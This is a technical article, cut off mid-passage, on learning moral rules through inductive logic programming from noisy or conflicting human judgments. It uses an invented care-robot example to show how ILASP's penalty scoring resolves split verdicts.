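# Noisy and conflicting moral judgments in logic-based rule learning

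## Learning moral rules from judged cases

Rule induction is a form of machine learning in which a program learns explicit logical rules from labelled examples. Researchers call it inductive logic programming (ILP) when the rules form a logic program. Since the mid-2000s, a few groups in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral reasoning into software, have used ILP to learn moral rules. People judge a set of cases, and the program looks for general rules that reproduce their verdicts. Much of the appeal is that the program produces a few lines that a nurse or an ethicist can read and dispute, whereas a neural network trained on the same verdicts produces a table of numeric weights.

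Verdicts are hard to learn from because people misread cases, get tired and contradict themselves. Careful people who have made no mistake also disagree about what is right. Either way, the learner gets a label that the best available rule does not fit, and the label does not show whether the cause was a mistake or a disagreement.

### From a case to an example

Suppose a care robot brings patients their medicine, and one of them refuses it. The robot may notify a doctor or leave the matter there. (The robot is an invention, and so are all the judgments about it below, though the dilemma is close to ones in the literature.) Before any learning can start, somebody has to write the case down as facts. A fact is a statement that the program treats as true, and it ends in a full stop:

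`serious_harm.`

This fact records that going without the medicine would seriously harm the patient. A second fact, `informed_refusal.`, records that the patient understands the consequences and refuses anyway. Everything else about the case (the patient's age, the hour, who else depends on her) is left out unless the encoding's designer provided a word for it.

A rule has a conclusion on the left, called the head, and conditions on the right, called the body. The sign between them reads "if":

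`notify :- serious_harm.`

Background knowledge consists of facts and rules that hold for every case and that the designers supply before learning begins. If refusing insulin always counted as seriously harmful, they could write that once instead of entering the harm case by case:

`serious_harm :- refused(insulin).`

The running example does without background knowledge and enters the harm directly.

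Moral rules usually have exceptions, and logic programs express them with the word "not":

`notify :- serious_harm, not informed_refusal.`

This "not" is weaker than the everyday one because it holds whenever the program cannot derive `informed_refusal`. Logicians call it negation as failure. It rests on the closed world assumption, which *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes as the convention that whatever is not explicitly true counts as false. The convention saves a lot of writing, but if nobody asked the patient why she refused, her record looks the same as that of a patient who refused in confusion. Under the rule above, the program sends for the doctor in both cases.

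The language of these examples is answer set programming (ASP). An answer set is, roughly, a consistent set of conclusions in which the program's facts and rules support every member. Given the fact `serious_harm` and the last rule, there is exactly one answer set, and it contains `serious_harm` and `notify`. Other ASP programs have no answer set, or several. A so-called choice rule is the quickest way to get several:

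`0 { notify } 1 :- serious_harm.`

It allows zero or one of the items in the braces, so a case of serious harm now has two answer sets, one with `notify` and one without.

What remains is to attach the verdict. ILASP, a learner of answer set programs, has a format for this that suits judged cases well. Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, build a positive example from things that must appear in an answer set, things that must not appear, and a context, meaning facts that apply to that example alone. One judge's verdict of "notify" on a case of serious harm becomes:

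`#pos(j1, {notify}, {}, {serious_harm.}).`

`j1` is a name for the judgment. For "do not notify", `notify` goes in the second pair of braces instead of the first. A hypothesis is a candidate set of learned rules. It covers the example if the hypothesis, the background knowledge and the context together have at least one answer set that contains everything in the first braces and nothing in the second. So `notify :- serious_harm.` covers `j1`, but an empty hypothesis does not, because under it the robot never notifies anyone.

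The user declares which words may appear in rule heads and which in bodies, and ILASP uses this to build a finite list of permitted rules. Every subset of the list is a candidate hypothesis. For the care robot, the head is always `notify`, and each of the two facts can appear in the body plainly, appear with "not", or be left out. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 permitted rules and 2⁹ = 512 candidate hypotheses, which is very small by the standards of the field. Size matters because every ILASP version that Law and colleagues review writes out the whole list of rules before searching. Among the hypotheses that cover all the examples, ILASP picks the shortest, counting each head and each condition as one.

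### What the ethical applications assume about their labels

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes an early application, the medical adviser MedEthEx. Its dilemma is very like the robot's. A competent adult has refused a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option is scored on the duties of preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. In one training case, a patient refuses, on long-standing religious grounds, an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2 on the three duties, and trying again scores +2, +2 and −1. Subtracting the second option's scores from the first's gives (−4, −4, 3). The ethicists judged that the health worker should accept the refusal because the decision was fully autonomous.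 The triple was therefore used as a positive example of one action being preferable to another, and the same triple with the signs reversed, (4, 4, −3), was used as a negative example.

The dilemma allows 18 possible cases. Four of them, each with its mirror image, were enough for the learner to find a principle that also covered the other 14. The principle is that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either any harm or the loss of a large benefit. This result depends on the verdicts in those four cases being right. Anderson and colleagues required the learned hypothesis to be complete and consistent, covering every positive example and no negative one. They took their verdicts from a published discussion by two bioethicists and from their own project's ethicist, and they wrote that the system can learn a principle only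 to the extent that ethical experts agree. A year later Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, described the input as "examples of correct ethical judgments".

If a second ethicist had wanted the health worker to try again in the antibiotic case, the training set would have contained (4, 4, −3) as both a positive and a negative example. No set of rules could have fit both, since it would have had to cover the point and also leave it uncovered. With only four training cases, this one dispute would have affected a quarter of the data.

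Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that the Andersons' method assumes the ethicist's intuition is correct and gives no guidance where ethicists have no consensus. Their test case is also about notifying: a patient declines a medicine that would only make him a little more comfortable, and the machine must decide whether to tell an overseer. By their account, the Andersons reply that machines should not be making the choice in such cases. Hooker and Kim answer that not making a choice is itself a choice. This seems hard to avoid for a care robot, since one that holds back whenever ethicists disagree has in practice not told the overseer. Hooker and Kim propose dropping intuitions and deriving the rules from Kantian tests of whether an agent's reasons are consistent, which means giving up learning from judged cases.

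Later work moved to ASP, partly because of those exceptions. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) teaches rules to a customer-service chatbot. A trainer enters a customer's question, the chatbot's answer and a verdict on the answer, and an incremental learner called ILED revises the rules one case at a time. In the worked example, the trainer first marks as unethical an answer that claims, without evidence, that a product is a healthy way to lose weight. The first rule ILED learns is too broad, because it treats every answer as unethical. The trainer then approves an answer that has supporting evidence, and ILED narrows the rule to answers without such evidence. It later adds a second rule for answers that spread a false belief.

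The procedure depends on treating each verdict as binding. When the current rules fail to cover a new case, the learner revises them until they do. If the trainer makes a mistake, the learner therefore revises the rules to fit the mistake. If a second trainer approves an answer with exactly the same recorded facts as one the first trainer condemned, the learner cannot add any condition that would distinguish the two. The paper does not provide a way to handle either problem.

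*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) comes closest to the running example. Its robot, Hal, works in a home for old people and asks a human "ethical teacher", Robin, about anything new. When a resident asks Hal to fetch her some insulin from another resident, Dave, Robin is concerned that Dave may be diabetic himself. The learning system, XHAIL, is given six annotated situations. In three, the record shows that the person with the insulin is not diabetic, and taking it is labelled acceptable. In the other three there is no such record, and taking it is labelled unethical. XHAIL learns that taking a person's insulin is unethical if `not notdiabetic` holds for that person. The `not` is negation as failure, so taking Dave's insulin counts as unethical unless Hal can establish that he is not diabetic.

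Robin is the only teacher, so there are no other judges to disagree with him. The paper also doesn't address the possibility that he misjudges a case, since the aim is rules consistent with his evaluations. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020), a more general survey, calls for rules that come either from competent judges or ethicists, or from a learner whose output ethicists then approve by consensus. This approval would provide a check on the learned rules, but it would not resolve how the learner should handle conflicting verdicts in its input.

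These demonstrations are small, and examples are scarce in ethics, so it makes sense to begin with clean ones. For most of their explanation of ILASP, Law and colleagues also assume that every label is correct. They then let a hypothesis leave an example uncovered, with a penalty. Without some such allowance, a learner is brittle enough to fail even on a small data set.

### Twenty-seven judgments

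Two groups of judges have given verdicts on the care robot's cases, 27 in all. The table gives the numbers. Both the robot and the numbers are invented.

| Facts in the record | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (no serious harm) | 5 "do not notify" | 5 "do not notify" | 10 |
| `serious_harm` | 5 "notify" | 5 "notify" | 10 |
| `serious_harm`, `informed_refusal` | 3 "notify" | 4 "do not notify" | 7 |

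Each judgment is one example. Its context contains only the facts in the first column, so the learner has no information about who gave the verdict or that person's group.

An empty hypothesis, which never notifies, gets ten of the first 20 judgments wrong, and the bare fact `notify.`, which always notifies, gets the other ten wrong. The shortest hypothesis that fits all 20 is `notify :- serious_harm.`, which has a length of two. A learner that requires a perfect fit finds it immediately.

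When the last seven judgments are included, the rule `notify :- serious_harm.` covers 23 of the 27. It makes the robot override informed refusals, which agrees with three of the seven judgments and contradicts four. Adding the condition `not informed_refusal` makes the robot respect informed refusals, so the hypothesis contradicts only three judgments and covers 24. None of the other 510 hypotheses does better, and neither would any hypothesis in a larger rule space.

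Every permitted rule has `notify` as its head and draws its conditions from the two recorded facts. The facts of a case therefore determine whether `notify` follows, and each case has exactly one answer set. The seven disputed judgments have identical contexts, so they all get the same answer set under any hypothesis. If that answer set contains `notify`, the four "do not notify" examples are not covered, and if it lacks `notify`, the three "notify" examples are not covered. Longer rules over the same two facts cannot help, because the seven records contain no difference that an extra condition could test. More judgments cannot help either, as long as these seven stay in. A hypothesis can therefore cover at most 24 of the 27 examples, and a learner that must cover every example returns nothing, not even the rule about serious harm, on which all 20 of the other judgments agree.

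There is a loophole in full ASP, which is why the running example allows only ordinary rules for `notify`. Let the learner add this choice rule to the hypothesis that reached 24:

`0 { notify } 1 :- serious_harm, informed_refusal.`

A case with both facts now has one answer set in which the robot notifies and another in which it does not. An example needs only one suitable answer set, so all 27 count as covered. Law and colleagues rightly use the same freedom to learn how coins behave from two sets of flips with different results, since a coin can land either way. But the fit is worthless for the robot, because the program would permit both actions in exactly the cases where somebody has to decide.

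So either the learned rules must leave some of the seven judgments uncovered or something about the set-up must change, and the counts alone do not show which. All three "notify" verdicts came from group 1 and all four "do not notify" verdicts from group 2, which suggests a difference in moral outlook, but seven judgments is a small sample and there are other possible explanations. The three people in group 1 may have read too quickly and missed the word "informed". They may have pictured patients with young children at home, which the encoding cannot express. Or the four in group 2 may have seen an exception that group 1 would accept if someone pointed it out. All of these explanations would produce the same 27 lines of input, so the input alone cannot show which is true.

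## Why judgments of the same case conflict

The seven judgments on a patient's informed refusal split three to four. Such a split could have at least six causes, and the right response depends on the cause, ranging from correcting a label to leaving it alone. Each definition below is a checkable claim about the judges or the record.

### Six sources of conflict

A slip is a verdict that the judge would withdraw on a second look because she misread the case or clicked the wrong button. If group 1 did miss the word "informed", its members' real view of the recorded case may well be "do not notify".

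Response instability occurs when a judge reads the same case properly at two different times, learns nothing in between, and still gives different verdicts. Slips and changes of mind can also make one judge's verdicts differ, but they count as separate sources of conflict. The seven judgments cannot show response instability, because nobody judged the case twice.

In a considered change of mind, a judge thinks the case over or hears an argument, and then stands by her new verdict. The robot's data set has no dates, so such a change could go unnoticed. If group 1 voted in January and a patients' advocate has since changed all three members' minds, their labels are out of date.

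A missing feature is a morally relevant fact that the description of a case leaves out. The judges may have known the fact but the encoding could not express it, or they may not have been told and made their own assumptions. If only group 1 had young children in mind, the groups judged different cases with the same record, so their judgments can conflict without either group being wrong.

When a rule has an unstated exception, the relevant fact is already in the record, but the judge applies the general rule because she has not thought of the exception. If this explains Group 1's verdicts, the group would change them once somebody mentioned the exception.

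Systematic disagreement consists of differences between judges that recur across cases. Group 1 may think that preventing serious harm outranks a patient's choice, and still think so after hearing and understanding group 2's exception. The data set cannot establish this because it has only one kind of case in which preventing harm conflicts with respecting the patient's choice. However, the three "notify" verdicts all came from the three members of group 1. If group membership made no difference and the verdicts were scattered at random over the seven people, that split would occur in one arrangement out of 35, or about 3% of the time. This suggests systematic disagreement, but the groups might also have used different forms or pictured different patients.

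### What each source predicts

Further questions can help to tell these sources apart.

| Source | Same judge, asked again | Other judges asked | Facts added | One feature changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Gives the verdict she meant to give | Few make the same slip | No effect, unless she now reads more carefully | Her verdict fits her usual pattern |
| Response instability | May give either verdict | Waver too, if they find the case close | A fact that tips the balance steadies her | A more one-sided case steadies her |
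| Considered change of mind | Gives the new verdict and keeps to it | Move if the same reasons persuade them | A new fact may have caused the change | Her verdicts on similar cases have moved too |
| Missing feature | Repeats herself while she pictures the same situation | Split by what they know or assume | The missing fact brings them together | Changing the missing fact changes the verdict |
| Unstated exception | Repeats herself until somebody mentions the exception | Split by whether they thought of it | No effect, since the fact is already there | Removing the fact behind the exception ends the conflict |
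| Systematic disagreement | Repeats herself | Split along the same lines in other cases | The split remains | The change moves one group and not the other |

The robot's data set already contains one of these tests. Without `informed_refusal`, the case is one of plain serious harm, on which all ten judges said "notify". So the informed refusal changed group 2's judgment but apparently not group 1's. A misread word, an overlooked exception and a real disagreement would each explain this about equally well. To separate the last two, somebody has to mention the exception to group 1 and see whether their judgment changes.

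These predictions are idealised, and two sources of conflict can operate at once. For example, a judge who is torn over a case is more likely to be swayed by a detail she has imagined.

### Asking the same judge again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patient descriptions had eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered so that participants would not recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions.

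On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons about 6 to 20% of the time. Their answers were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less stable when the features were evenly divided. The researchers also measured how difficult each comparison was for each participant. They estimated how much weight the participant gave to each feature, then used those weights to calculate how close the two patients came. Answers were less stable when the two patients were closer, when participants answered more slowly, and when participants habitually weighed many features at once.

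Instability in close cases is a problem for anyone learning rules. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that these cases are the most informative about where a person draws the line. We learn much more about the limits of the duty to notify from an informed refusal than from an easy case of serious harm, but a judge may waver on the refusal.

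Six repeated questions might not reveal a broader change in how somebody decides, so Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's 60 answers from each session. They then compared the predictions of the same participant's models on 10,000 random pairs of patients. They call low agreement between the models, corrected for chance, "model instability". Models from sessions further apart tended to agree less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

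They then split the participants at the median on each kind of stability and trained models to predict their answers. For models trained on one person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. For GPT-2, a language model fine-tuned on everybody's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Some of these errors are unavoidable. If a person departs from her usual answer a fifth of the time, a program that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong a fifth of the time.

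Participants whose repeated answers were stable tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues concede that choices alone, even over several sessions, do not show which explanation is right.

Boerstler and colleagues had earlier run two smaller studies of the same kind, with 19 and 52 participants after exclusions and up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants changed their answers 10 to 15% of the time on comparisons that divided the group, and about 1% of the time or less on uncontroversial ones.

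The larger study also checked for slips by asking participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Haste does not seem to have been the problem either, because answers that went against a participant's usual choice took longer. In one comparison, they averaged 13.7 seconds, against 9.1 for the participant's usual answer. This is decent evidence against wrong clicks but weaker evidence against misreading, since someone who has skipped a word will still confirm her choice.

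Boerstler and colleagues also compared models fitted to different sessions. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the roughly 74% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the method, because models fitted to different sessions agreed only about 88% of the time even when the answers were generated from a fixed rule. The 6-point gap also probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others. Each same-person model was fitted to one session, while the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, and models fitted to less data are less reliable.

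None of this shows whether people had reasons for the changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) investigated this question in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*. They gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and asked the same questions again about a week later. Depending on the dilemma, between 8% and 20% of participants crossed from one side of a seven-point scale to the other, moving an average of 3.6 points.

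A change of mind for good reasons ought to last, so participants judged the dilemmas a third time, and 241 of them remained in the analysis. The odds of switching sides were almost five times as high for those who had already switched once. Participants who reported changing their minds after thinking or talking about a dilemma accounted for under a fifth of the switches. Self-reports are fallible and a week is short, but both results suggest that considered changes of mind were a minority of the switches.

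These rates allow a rough estimate of how often accidental slips would produce the split in the robot's seven judgments. Suppose all seven judges lean towards "do not notify" and each departs from it independently. At a slip rate of 2%, exactly three of the seven would say "notify" about once in 3,900 tries. At 20%, the top of Keswani and colleagues' range, it would happen about one time in nine. At that higher rate, instability could easily produce a three-to-four split, but it would put all three contrary verdicts in group 1 only about once in 300 tries, so it explains the whole pattern poorly.

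### Asking other judges and adding facts

The simplest measure of agreement between judges is how often they give the same verdict. It flatters them, because two people tossing coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected from how often each judge uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa also measures agreement beyond chance, but for more than two judges.

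For a test of language models in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026), three people chose between two options in each of 100 everyday dilemmas. One pair of judges agreed on 65% of the dilemmas. Their kappa was 0.30, which implies chance agreement of about 50%, since (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30. Kappa for all three judges was 0.32.

The same three people then read a negative consequence of each option and chose again, but kappa rose only to 0.36. If they had disagreed mainly because they imagined different consequences, spelling the consequences out should have raised agreement more. The judges may still have lacked other facts, and they may have been inclined to keep their first answers. Carelessness is a less likely explanation. When they were asked which option would be better for the person described in the dilemma, their kappa was 0.92, so they evidently understood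 the cases but disagreed about what to do.

Agreement can also be much higher. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 items from ETHICS, a collection of short moral questions. The judges agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.755. The researchers had kept only short, clear items, whereas Shafiei and colleagues attribute their low agreement to the ambiguity of many of their dilemmas. Agreement therefore depends on how the cases are chosen as well as on who judges them.

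A single agreement figure can also obscure where the conflict lies. In the robot's data set, the judges agree completely on two kinds of case, but only 9 of the 21 possible pairs of judges agree on informed refusals. Averaged over the three kinds of case, agreement is 81% and chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is about 0.62. That looks respectable even though the judges are divided on informed refusals, the only kind of case that requires judgment.

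Machidon and colleagues also asked the judges for their reasons, and the judges agreed much less on these. Judges who called an act wrong ticked the principles it violated on a list of ten, which included harm and promise-keeping. The number of principles that both judges in a pair ticked, divided by the number that at least one of them ticked, averaged 0.42. When asked why an excuse did or did not count (for example, because the duty was impossible to fulfil or because the excuse was irrelevant), two judges gave the same answer 63% of the time. A fixed list probably exaggerates the differences, because two people can tick different boxes for much the same thought.

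Agreement on easy cases is weak evidence that judges share a rule. All ten judges want the robot to notify a doctor about clear, serious harm. But one may think that preventing harm comes first, and another that it comes first unless the patient has made an informed choice. Their judgments can differ only when the patient has made such a choice.

Telling people how others judged a case might help separate their errors from their moral convictions. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how this information affects people's judgments. The study used 135 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 54,827 verdicts from its users. Each of 2,159 participants judged two disputes, then judged them again after seeing how the forum had split, how certain each side had sounded, or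 both, or after doing an unrelated task.

In the control group, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning that the participant changed the verdict or kept it with less confidence. The rate was 15.9% among participants who saw the split, with 27.3% for those who learned that they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority. Seeing the split also made some participants more confident. Among judgments with room for more confidence, 25.9% strengthened, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

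The participants had learned nothing new about the disputes themselves. Chen and colleagues say that their results do not show whether the revised judgments were better. If the robot's designers go back to group 1, they should probably withhold group 2's votes at first. Otherwise a switch to "do not notify" could be deference to a majority, and the data would not distinguish that from a corrected slip.

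### What repeated labels add

Most machine-learning research treats variation in labels either as signal or as noise, according to *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025), which declines to assign it to one side in advance. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to divide it up. In their framework, the label that judge i gives to case j on occasion t depends on five quantities:

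- μ(j), the answer that the judges share
- δ(i, j), this judge's own lasting interpretation of this case
- β(j), the difficulty of the case
- ρ(i), the judge's general tendencies, such as strictness or carelessness
- σ(i, j, t), passing influences such as tiredness

The letters in brackets show that δ and σ differ only in that σ can change from one occasion to the next. If each judge sees each case only once, the analyst cannot tell whether a contrary verdict reflects a lasting view or a one-time lapse. Many training sets have only one label for the whole case, so the analyst cannot even compare judges, and a hard case, a strict judge and a slip may all produce the same label.

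Suppose each of the robot's seven judges is torn and says "notify" with probability 3/7 each time she is asked. One round then gives three "notify" verdicts on average. If instead three judges always say "notify" and four never do, one round gives exactly three. A second round is enough to tell these two extremes apart, because the settled judges would all repeat their verdicts, while seven torn judges would all do so less than 1% of the time.

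Real judges fall somewhere between the two, and Boerstler and colleagues' data show where for one comparison between patients. Across all participants, 53% of choices went to one patient and 47% to the other, about what random choice would produce. But individual participants gave their own usual answer 86% of the time, whereas someone choosing at random 20 times would give their more frequent answer only about 59% of the time. So most of the split came from differences between people, which a data set with one answer per person would have concealed. The study used 12 of the 60 places in every session for repeats to measure this consistency.

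A considered change of mind does not fit the framework well. Chew and colleagues treat a judge's interpretation of a case as stable, so if she changes her view for good reasons, σ includes that change along with passing influences such as tiredness. A third round of questions would help tell the two apart, because only the considered change should persist.

Repetition also fails to separate three of the six sources. A judge who is picturing young children, a judge who has overlooked an exception and a judge who disagrees on principle will each repeat their verdict. Asking for reasons helps to distinguish them. Chew and colleagues tested their framework on a data set in which four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, and explained each label. Two months later the same people reviewed the labels and explanations without knowing whose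 they were. When somebody rejected her own earlier label and explanation, the researchers could count that label as an error by her own standard. For group 1, an explanation such as "she has small children" would reveal the missing feature.

Their results depended heavily on the definition of error. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, most of the variation they could attribute came from some items being harder than others (a standard deviation of 0.74), with less from differences between people (0.30) and between occasions (0.22). When they counted only labels that the annotator later rejected, the variation between items almost vanished (0.05) and the variation between people was large (1.19), meaning that people differed in how often they stood by their own labels. The task had nothing to do with ethics. Moral verdicts raise a further problem, because people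 dispute whether a correct answer exists.

### Does disagreement mean that somebody is wrong?

Suppose the robot's designers run every test and neither group changes its verdict. The record is complete, and group 1 has heard the exception and rejects it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong would say that the two verdicts cannot both be correct, because they are incompatible judgments of the same act in the same circumstances. Their argument assumes that moral judgments can be correct or incorrect in a fairly ordinary sense. Moral realists accept this assumption because they believe in moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong add that we cannot know which verdict to trust, if either, without an independent way to tell which is right. They see little difference here between two equally competent people who disagree and one person who contradicts herself a week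 later.

A moral relativist rejects the assumption, holding that a verdict is correct or incorrect only relative to a moral outlook. "Notify" may then be correct by group 1's standards and "do not notify" by group 2's. Chew and colleagues' individual interpretations look like a statistical version of this view, but a realist can also use them to model accurately what each judge thinks, including the judges who are mistaken.

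The two verdicts may also be compatible. Boerstler and colleagues note that a participant who finds two patients equally deserving can choose one today and the other tomorrow without changing her underlying view. Similarly, "notify" on the robot's form might mean that the robot must notify a doctor or only that it may. If both actions are permissible, all seven judges could be right, even if moral realism is true. Adding an "either is acceptable" option to the form would show how much of the conflict is of this kind.

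Even if group 1 is mistaken, "noise" is a poor word for its errors. The word suggests random scatter that averages out over enough measurements, but group 1's errors would all be in the same direction, and asking more people who share its outlook would produce more of them. A majority vote would not reliably identify the error either, since four people can be wrong as easily as three. Machidon and colleagues use the majority verdict as a point of comparison and explicitly do not treat it as moral truth. If nobody is mistaken, discarding the three verdicts loses accurate information about what group 1 believes.

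It is safer to define label noise relative to the judge, as a label that differs from the one she would give if attentive and informed about the case. Realists and relativists can both use this definition. It counts as noise both slips and verdicts that overlook an exception the judge herself accepts. A verdict from a judge who pictured young children may be sound for the case she had in mind, and then the error is in the record. If a judge has since changed her mind for good reasons, her old label was accurate when she gave it. An unstable verdict is noise if it departs from her settled view, but the definition gives no answer when she is truly torn, because she then has no settled view. Systematic disagreement is not noise on this definition, whichever group is right about the patient.

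## How ILASP scores rules when labels may be wrong

ILASP handles all six sources of conflict the same way. A hypothesis may leave a judgment uncovered, but this adds a fixed penalty to its score. The user sets the penalty, and ILASP searches for the hypothesis that best balances short rules against covering more judgments.

### The learning task

Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, define the task formally. A task T consists of background knowledge, a list of permitted rules and a set of weighted examples. A weighted example is an ordinary example with a name and a penalty, which is either a positive whole number or infinity. Three definitions then give the score of a hypothesis H:

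- uncov(H, T) is the set of examples that H does not cover.
- pen(H, T) is the sum of the penalties of the examples in uncov(H, T).
- S(H, T) = |H| + pen(H, T), where |H| is the length of H.

H is a solution if its score is finite. It is an optimal solution if, in addition, no other hypothesis has a lower score.

ILASP's *Noisy Examples*, a page of the official manual, gives the syntax. The penalty follows the name of the example, after an @ sign:

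`#pos(j1@2, {notify}, {}, {serious_harm.}).`

Leaving this judgment uncovered carries a penalty of 2. If the user omits the @ sign and the number, the penalty is infinite, and every solution must cover the example. A user can therefore easily turn one judge's verdict into a requirement by accident.

Two judges who give the same verdict on the same record produce two examples with different names, and a hypothesis that covers neither incurs both penalties. If each judgment has a penalty of 1, the designers could replace the robot's 27 judgments with four examples whose penalties are 10, 10, 4 and 3 without changing any hypothesis's score. The score also ignores who gave each judgment, so one judge who answers three times counts as much as three judges. This can distort the score when designers repeat questions to measure response instability. If one member of group 1 had said "notify" in three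 sessions and the designers entered all three answers, there would be five "notify" verdicts on informed refusals against four.

All the examples so far have been positive, which a hypothesis covers if at least one answer set fits. ILASP also accepts negative examples, written `#neg`, which a hypothesis covers only if no answer set fits. (It can learn from preferences between answer sets too, but the robot's data has none.) Negative examples help with the choice-rule loophole. If the designers enter each "do not notify" verdict as a negative example with `notify` in the first braces, a hypothesis covers the verdict only if `notify` appears in no answer set. A choice rule that permits both actions then fails on the four verdicts that respect an informed refusal. With ordinary rules each case has one answer set, so the two encodings give the same scores.

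### The rule and its exception

Two hypotheses are in serious contention for the robot. H1 is `notify :- serious_harm.` and H2 is `notify :- serious_harm, not informed_refusal.`

| | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 | 3 |
| Uncovered judgments | 4 | 3 |
| Score with penalty 1 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Score with penalty 2 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 3 + 6 = 9 |

At both penalties, the other 510 hypotheses all score worse than the better of these two. At penalty 1 the two tie and ILASP may return either, so whether the robot overrides informed refusals depends on an arbitrary choice inside the solver. At penalty 2 the hypothesis with the exception scores best, so ILASP returns it.

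The general condition is short. Let k be the number of judgments that support the exception, m the number against it and p the penalty on each. Both hypotheses cover the other 20 judgments, so these make no difference. H1 scores 2 + pk and H2 scores 3 + pm, so H2 wins when

p(k − m) > 1.

When the exception has the majority, k − m is the vote margin. The margin is 1 for the robot's split of four to three, for a split of 400 to 399, and for one judge whom nobody contradicts. ILASP makes the same choice in all three cases, although the amount of disagreement is very different. A split of eight to six has the same proportions as four to three, but its margin is 2, so at penalty 1 ILASP learns the exception instead of reaching a tie.

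When the penalty is 2 or more, ILASP selects the rule supported by the majority, even if the margin is only one vote. If the votes are tied, it selects the shorter rule.

The winning score does change with the number of judges. With a penalty of 2, it is 9 when four judges disagree with three, and 3 + 2 × 399 = 801 when 400 disagree with 399. A user could tell from the score of 801 that the rule leaves many judgments uncovered, but not whether the cause is a near-even split or hundreds of unrelated slips on easy cases. The learned rule is the same either way.

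An exception that takes more words to state needs a wider margin. Suppose the judges respect a refusal only if it is informed and the patient is an adult. With ordinary rules for `notify`, ILASP has to write this as two rules, one for serious harm without an informed refusal and one for serious harm to a patient who is not an adult. Their combined length is 6, four more than H1, so they beat H1 only when p(k − m) > 4, which at penalty 1 means a margin of at least five. A rare exception may never collect that many judgments, even if it is sound. Law and colleagues describe a similar problem when one kind of label is much scarcer than another. They sometimes give the scarce examples higher penalties so that the learner does not treat them all as noise.

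*Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, Law's doctoral thesis (2018), gives an example of the trade-off between a hypothesis's length and its penalties. Fifty examples require a conclusion that holds only if the learner adds a certain one-word fact, and 48 examples rule that conclusion out. Each example that the hypothesis fails to satisfy adds a penalty of 1. The empty hypothesis scores 50, while the fact scores 49 (1 for its length plus 48 in penalties), so ILASP prefers the fact because it has the lower score.

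Length also depends on how the designers chose to describe the cases. Suppose they had used one word, `harm_unrefused`, for serious harm without an informed refusal, and another, `harm_refused`, for serious harm with one. Respecting refusals would then take a single rule of length 2:

`notify :- harm_unrefused.`

Overriding refusals would take a second rule, `notify :- harm_refused.`, for a total length of 4. At penalty 1, the same judgments would give scores of 5 for respecting refusals and 8 for overriding them, breaking the tie. An even split between the judges would now favour the patient's choice, whereas under the original encoding it favours the doctor's involvement, even though nobody would have changed a moral view. I consider this a more serious weakness than the choice of penalty, because a designer who picks names for facts may not realise that she is also deciding close moral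 questions.

### From an uncovered judgment to a constraint

ILASP could score the robot's 512 hypotheses one by one. A list of 100 permitted rules, however, allows about 10³⁰ hypotheses, so the two most recent versions, ILASP3 and ILASP4, work by elimination. Law (2021), in *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming*, describes a loop of four steps:

1. Hypothesis search finds the hypothesis with the lowest provisional score. This is its length plus the penalties of the examples it is already known to miss.
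2. Counterexample search looks for an example that the hypothesis misses and that the provisional score has not yet counted. If there is none, ILASP returns the hypothesis.
3. Conflict analysis works out a condition on the rules that any hypothesis must meet to cover this example. Law calls it a coverage constraint.
4. Constraint propagation attaches the same constraint to every other example that a hypothesis cannot cover without meeting it.

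The loop then starts again. At the outset there are no constraints, so the empty hypothesis comes first, with a provisional score of 0. It misses the judgments that call for notifying a doctor about plain serious harm. To cover one of these, a hypothesis must contain at least one of the four permitted rules that apply when `serious_harm` is the only recorded fact:

`notify.`

`notify :- serious_harm.`

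`notify :- not informed_refusal.`

`notify :- serious_harm, not informed_refusal.`

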